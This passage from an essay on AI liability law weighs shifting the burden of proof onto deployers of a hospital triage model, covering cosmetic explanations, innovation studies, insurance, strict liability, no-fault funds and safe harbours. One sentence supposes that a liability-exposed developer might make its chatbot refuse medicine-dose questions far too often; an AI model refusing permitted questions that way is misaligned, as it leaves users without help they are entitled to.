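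A patient can identify the system much more easily, because she knows which hospital sent her home. The expert group's "logging by design" proposal includes a presumption that applies when logs are missing. This would remove the hospital's advantage in choosing a version of the model that doesn't keep logs over one that does. The proposal would not penalise a hospital for using a more accurate opaque model, as long as the hospital keeps good logs.

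All these incentives weaken if the deployer cannot pay the full damages. A deployer with only €200,000 cannot lose more than that, so under the shifted burden its expected liability is €1,800 a year with the opaque system and €1,000 with the explainable one. Explainability is then worth €800 a year to it, instead of €4,000.

Ramakrishnan makes a similar point about catastrophes. A developer worth less than $1 trillion could release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it. If the law instead excused a developer that took care, the developer would have at least some reason to do so, even if it bore the burden of persuasion.

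### Explanations made for the courtroom

A company that needs an explanation to win its case may produce one that explains very little. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, made this criticism of the EU's AI Liability Directive before the Commission withdrew it. They expected companies to spend heavily on explainable models to avoid the directive's presumption of causation, even if these models were no safer or more accurate. They feared that AI governance would become a "box-ticking" exercise.

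The incentive was probably weaker than they suggest, because the claimant normally had to prove fault before the presumption could apply. A deployer that was confident it had taken care had less need for an explanation. Chung and colleagues also thought that a simple account that a consumer might understand would not be enough to overcome the presumption. A company would probably have to publish its data and methods in detail.

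In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 already requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons, and a low score is not a sufficient reason. Chung and colleagues think this rules out black-box systems whose main factors nobody can isolate. But a lender can always run an explanation method such as SHAP and report the factors it ranks highest. Bordt and colleagues found that different methods can name different factors for the same decision, so a lender could formally comply with the rule without giving the applicant reliable reasons.

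The worked example shows why cosmetic explanations are tempting. Suppose the opaque deployer produces a plausible chart for each lawsuit, and courts treat its system as explainable. It then loses 50% of cases instead of 90%, saving €4,000 a year. A truly explainable system would save the same amount but might cost far more than free software that draws charts. The deployer would choose the charts, and the courts would know no more than before about who was at fault.

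The outcome changes if the claimant's expert can test the model. If experts show that the chart is worthless in three out of four cases, the deployer will lose 90% of those cases and 50% of the rest. Its expected liability is then €8,000 a year, so the charts save it only €1,000. It would now pay up to €3,000 a year more for an explainable system than for the charts. But most claimants would need both access to the model and money for an expert, and shifting the burden of proof provides neither.

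## Innovation, cost and the alternatives to a shifted burden

Shifting the burden of proof may encourage hospitals to buy explainable models and keep better records, but it could also lead some to give up AI systems that do more good than harm. How serious that risk is depends on what a deployer has to prove and whether another rule would compensate injured people at a lower cost.

### The case against shifting the burden

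Suppose a patient brings a weak claim for €200,000 against a small clinic that used its triage model carefully but kept poor records. Defending the case would cost €40,000. If the patient bears the burden of proof and has a 10% chance of winning, the clinic should pay no more than €60,000 to settle. If the clinic has to prove its care and has a 60% chance of losing, it should pay up to €160,000. Shifting the burden raises the most the clinic should pay by €100,000, although the evidence is the same.

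Insurers would pass these costs on through higher premiums, and small firms would find it hardest to protect themselves. If proper monitoring costs €50,000 a year, a hospital group that rates 500,000 patients pays 10 cents per rating, while a clinic that rates 5,000 pays €10.

A shifted burden also makes it harder for courts to screen out weak claims. Ramakrishnan argues that judges can protect useful activities by dismissing some negligence claims early. Early dismissal is easy when the claimant has no evidence of carelessness, but much harder when the defendant has to supply evidence of care.

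The loss to society is larger if most of a system's benefits go to people other than the deployer. Ramakrishnan uses this point against strict liability. A business that pays for all the harm it causes, but receives only part of the benefit it creates, may abandon a worthwhile activity. He thinks liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market or reduced their production. Liability can also distort smaller choices. A developer that had to pay whenever someone used its chatbot's information about medicine doses for self-harm might make the chatbot refuse questions about doses far too often.

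How strongly the argument counts against a shifted burden depends on what the deployer has to prove. Suppose that each year a triage model saves a hospital €30,000 in staff time and improves patients' health by an amount worth €100,000, but causes €50,000 of harm even with proper care. Society's net gain is €80,000 a year. The table uses the shares of lost cases from earlier examples.

| Rule | Share of cases the hospital loses | Yearly cost to the hospital | Does it keep the model? |
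|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 100% | €50,000 | No |
| It must explain the output | 90% | €45,000 | No |
| It must prove that it took care | 11% | €5,500 | Yes |

Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability, would deal with the problem by subsidising AI development that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change a developer's decisions about particular capabilities. Even a heavily subsidised developer would have reason to block its model from writing useful code if the developer had to pay whenever a user misused that code. The subsidy would have to reward specific capabilities in specific circumstances, and he doubts a legislature could manage this.

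Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, objects more broadly to laws aimed at new technologies. He argues that large companies help shape such laws, which then protect them from competitors, and that the general law of fraud, contract and negligence can usually cope. This is a better argument against a special statute for AI than against shifting burdens in general. American courts created the rule in *Haft* for a motel pool, and could apply the same reasoning to a hospital's software.

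### Evidence on liability and innovation

The main studies of liability and innovation do not isolate the effect of the burden of proof, but some cover similar costs.

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. At their average level, liability costs raised research spending relative to firm size by 15%. The effect became negative only when liability costs were very high. The increase probably occurred because firms facing lawsuits invest in safer designs. But the study compared different firms in one period, and firms with risky products may both pay more for liability insurance and do more research.

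Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, found that liability risk reduced innovation in medical implants. Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, and injured patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for the implants. Other suppliers, fearing similar lawsuits, began to withdraw from the whole implant market. The study compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, excluding jaw and breast implants because both had led to lawsuits. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year.

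Congress exempted such suppliers from liability in 1998, provided they had not helped to design or make the implants. Patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

Galasso and Luo expect similar problems in AI, where a large supplier may serve many small firms that would go bankrupt if they lost a major lawsuit. The developer of a general-purpose model is in a similar position to DuPont because it can refuse to serve hospitals and still have plenty of other customers, while a company that sells only triage models cannot. Placing the burden of proof on deployers alone would not directly expose either developer to liability, but it could do so indirectly if clinics went bankrupt and patients had nobody else to sue.

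In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) studied how lawsuits affected new products at 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. During a major set of lawsuits, which lasted about seven years on average, the firms being sued were about 40% less likely to seek approval for new products in the same category. Other firms in that category also slowed down, but by less. The decline did not spread to other categories, and it ended soon after the lawsuits did. Devices introduced during and after the litigation were safer than earlier ones. The study suggests that if shifting the burden led to more lawsuits, innovation would slow temporarily in the affected product categories and safety would improve somewhat.

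The evidence most relevant to a rule for deployers comes from an earlier study by the same researchers, which they summarise in both papers. American states that reduced doctors' malpractice liability later had fewer patents for medical devices. Like the hospital, doctors use devices but do not make them, and they may have less reason to demand safer equipment when they have less to fear from lawsuits. However, these reforms changed how much liability doctors faced, not who bore the burden of proof.

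The European Commission also had to consider innovation when it proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022. Its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)496* (2022) cites a 2020 survey in which liability was one of the top three barriers to using AI. Technology's Legal Edge's *The AI Liability Directive* (2022) reports that 33% of all companies named it. Among companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so, 43% named liability, more than named any other external obstacle.

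The Commission took this as a reason to clarify the rules, but a company might cite liability because the rules are unclear or because it does not want to pay damages. Easing the claimant's burden might reassure the first company and worry the second. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2022) on the draft impact assessment was "positive with reservations". DIGITALEUROPE's *New liability rules* (2022), a statement from a technology industry association, argued that there was not enough evidence for separate AI rules and that new ones could increase uncertainty.

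According to *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, by the Brussels think tank ECIPE, the Commission roughly estimated that its other proposal, the Product Liability Directive, would raise companies' liability insurance premiums by 25% on average, or €10,000 a year for a company paying €40,000. But that figure also covers the extension of liability to software and to new kinds of damage, so easing the burden of proof alone should raise premiums by less.

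### What insurers have done

Some insurers have responded to AI by refusing to cover it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offered them clauses from January 2026 that remove harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has a broader clause that excludes all AI from some professional and management policies. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on AI and professional services, assumes that an uninsured firm can pay 15% of what it could pay with insurance. On that assumption, a claimant who won €1 million from a firm that had lost its €1 million cover would collect only €150,000, whoever bore the burden of proof.

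Other insurers see a new market. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI risk with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers had taken a public position on 461 of the combinations. They advertised cover in about 53% of these, excluded the risk in 20% and were unclear in 27%. These figures describe public statements, and insurers may pay fewer claims than their advertising suggests. The products include one for small businesses, which the insurer HSB launched in March 2026.

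Insurers find it hardest to cover a failure that affects many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, and each has a 1% chance per year of a €1 million claim. If the hospitals' failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will very rarely face more than 20. If they all use the same model, and the 1% is the chance that it fails everywhere, the insurer will pay nothing in most years but could owe €1 billion in a single year. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author works for a company that insures AI.

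American insurers introduced these exclusions while claimants generally still bore the burden of proof, so a shifted burden cannot explain them. Shifting the burden could, however, make a shared failure more expensive, because more of the resulting claims would succeed. A hospital whose records showed that it had noticed the bad ratings within a day and switched the model off could then defend itself much better than one that had kept using it for a month.

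### The cost of leaving the burden alone

Uncertainty can also discourage companies from using AI. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their adoption of AI because they worried about errors and malfunctions. In another survey, more than 90% of businesses wanted insurance designed for advanced AI. Clearer rules on who pays would help insurers set prices but would not make errors less common.

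A stronger reply is that people injured by a system subsidise it if they cannot recover their losses. In the triage example, the model causes €50,000 of harm a year. If only 10% of that harm is compensated, the people it injures bear the other €45,000, while the hospital and all its other patients get the benefits. Ramakrishnan cites *Powell v Fall*, an 1880 case in which an English judge said that a dangerous machine that did not earn enough to cover the damage it caused was "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed".

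That goes too far for the triage model, which does more good than harm even though the hospital could not afford to compensate all the injured patients. But the benefit to other patients does not justify making the injured bear the losses. A public fund could spread the cost among everyone who benefits.

### Who pays when the cause stays unknown

Suppose the patient can show that the triage model's low rating led to her injury, but nobody can establish whether carelessness or a defect was to blame. The table shows who would normally bear the loss under each approach.

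| Approach | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| Disclosure alone | Patient |
| Burden on the hospital to prove care | Hospital, if it cannot prove its care |
| Hacker's scheme | The company responsible for the medical AI system |
| General strict liability | Developer |
| No-fault fund | Everyone who pays into the fund |
| Safe harbour for audited systems | Patient, if the system passed its audit |
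| Regulation before release | Patient, unless another rule compensates her |

Disclosure is the cheapest of these alternatives for a careful deployer, and it would have helped most of the people in the Horizon cases. But it does not help a patient who has seen every record and still cannot tell what happened.

#### Strict liability for some systems

In *The European AI Liability Directives* (2023), the German law professor Philipp Hacker thought the Commission's 2022 proposals were half-hearted because they relied on disclosure and narrow presumptions. He proposed strict liability for high-risk systems that should never harm anyone, such as self-driving cars and medical AI. High-risk systems that have to disappoint some people in order to work, such as credit scoring, would face only rebuttable presumptions.

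Bank lending illustrates the reason for the division. If a bank were strictly liable for the effects of rejecting loan applicants, it might have to compensate people who could never have repaid their loans. Under a presumption, the bank could defend itself by showing that its scores were accurate.

A triage model does not fit neatly into either group. Hacker's examples put it with medical AI, but it also ranks people. If 15 patients arrive and there are 10 beds, five of them have to wait even if the model is perfect. A court would need to distinguish harm caused by a wrong rating from harm caused by the shortage of beds.

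Hacker would apply presumptions instead of strict liability to small and medium-sized companies. That answers part of the objection about small firms, but a patient could then have a weaker claim simply because a small company made the device that injured her. He would also protect companies that meet clear safety standards, which would set numerical limits where possible.

#### General strict liability and insolvency

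Weil argues for strict liability because a claimant may be unable to name a reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the system at all can be negligent if the remaining risk is too high. He cites Lord Reid's remark in *Bolton v Stone* (1951) that if cricket creates a substantial risk on a particular ground, "it should not be played there at all". Similarly, Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use.

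This reply works for a recklessly released model, but not for a triage model that prevents more deaths than it causes. Releasing that model is reasonable, so a patient it injures would still need strict liability or evidence of some other lapse to recover damages.

Ramakrishnan's objection about disasters that would bankrupt the developer also applies to smaller sums. In another of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a model that could cause $200 billion of damage, and the developer can choose between three safety programmes. The last two columns follow from his figures.

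| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected loss if liable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic programme, even though the advanced one would prevent $1 billion of expected damage for an extra $40 million. Under negligence, if the advanced programme counts as reasonable care, the developer can adopt it for $50 million and owe nothing after a disaster. That is cheaper than the basic programme, which would cost $60 million in total.

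Ramakrishnan thinks negligence also gives the developer a significant reason to adopt the comprehensive programme. But on these figures, the programme costs $190 million more than the basic one and escaping liability saves at most $50 million, so only a regulator could make the developer adopt it.

A developer that has to prove its care can still have an incentive to adopt the advanced programme. If it does so and has an 80% chance of convincing a court, its total expected cost is $55 million, compared with $60 million for the basic programme. But if that chance falls below 60%, the basic programme becomes cheaper. A burden that careful developers usually cannot meet therefore has the same weakness as strict liability.

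#### No-fault funds

A no-fault fund compensates injured people without requiring proof that anyone was careless. The United States has one for vaccine injuries, which it finances with a small tax on each dose. If a listed injury appears within a set time after vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. A fund for patients harmed by triage models could likewise list injuries that often follow delayed treatment of a heart attack.

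Suppose hospitals make a million ratings a year, and 100 of them lead to serious injuries costing €200,000 each. A levy of €22 per rating would cover the injuries and leave €2 million for administration. Injured patients would not need a lawyer or an explanation. But if every hospital paid the same levy, a careless one would gain little by improving. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use test results to set prices, and a fund could set its levy the same way.

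It is hard to explain why only victims of AI should qualify for public compensation, when a nurse's mistake can cause the same injury as a triage model's. Ramakrishnan sees a case for such compensation but doubts that it should cover only harm from AI. New Zealand avoids the problem by compensating many injuries from medical treatment without proof of fault, whether or not a computer was involved.

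#### Safe harbours and regulation

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it meets a set standard. American law offers makers of medical devices similar protection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state claims over devices that have passed the regulator's strictest review. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits over such devices fell after the ruling. They also found that litigation led firms to make safer devices, so complete protection from lawsuits may reduce safety.

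The audit standard also needs to be chosen carefully. Suppose an auditor approves triage models that miss no more than 40 of every 1,000 heart attacks. The model in an earlier example would pass because it missed 36 per 1,000 overall, even though it missed 45 per 1,000 among women. A woman it injured would then lose her claim because of an average made up mostly of men. A more modest safe harbour would let her claim proceed after a successful audit but return the burden of proof to her. She could then use the figures for women as evidence.

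The law professor Catherine Sharkey would combine regulation before release with product liability afterwards, as the United States does for medicines. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she argues that early tests cannot reveal every risk to regulators, because new risks appear once a larger and more varied group of people uses a product. Lawsuits give companies a reason to look for those risks and can bring them to the regulator's attention. She thinks liability is especially useful while there are few rules for AI.

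Lawsuits also depend on what regulators publish. Between 1999 and 2019, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration kept some reports of harm from about 100 categories of medical device in a database closed to the public. Galasso and Luo found that the availability of public reports significantly affected the likelihood of lawsuits. A regulator that collects hospitals' reports about a triage model could therefore help patients by publishing them.

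### Looking past the black box

All these approaches assume that AI creates an unusual problem for liability law. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, Kim (2023) argues that describing AI as an autonomous and unexplainable black box misdirects the law. A machine-learning system calculates outputs from inputs using mathematical functions people chose and data people supplied. It causes harm only through a particular application, and the main legal difficulty is that many people contributed to the result.

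The triage model is equally opaque however a hospital uses it, but the risk to patients depends on the application. If the hospital uses it to decide who can go home, a patient may die because of a low rating. It is much safer for nurses to make that decision first and use the model only to catch patients they have missed, because a low rating then leaves a patient no worse off than if the hospital had never bought it.

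Kim warns that describing AI as a black box can lead lawmakers to underestimate how far people can prevent harm, and courts to overlook the human conduct that caused it. That is a good reason not to presume fault merely because a model is opaque. But it does not help a patient to know that a model's calculations follow fixed rules if she cannot interpret its millions of numerical settings, or that people are responsible if she cannot tell which of them made the mistake.

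Suppose a hospital's engineer disconnected the blood pressure readings from its AI model, its manager chose the cut-off score, and its nurse stopped checking the results. None of these decisions was hidden inside the model, but the patient still knows much less about them than the hospital does. There is therefore a case for making the hospital produce the evidence, even if the model's opacity isn't why the patient lacks it.
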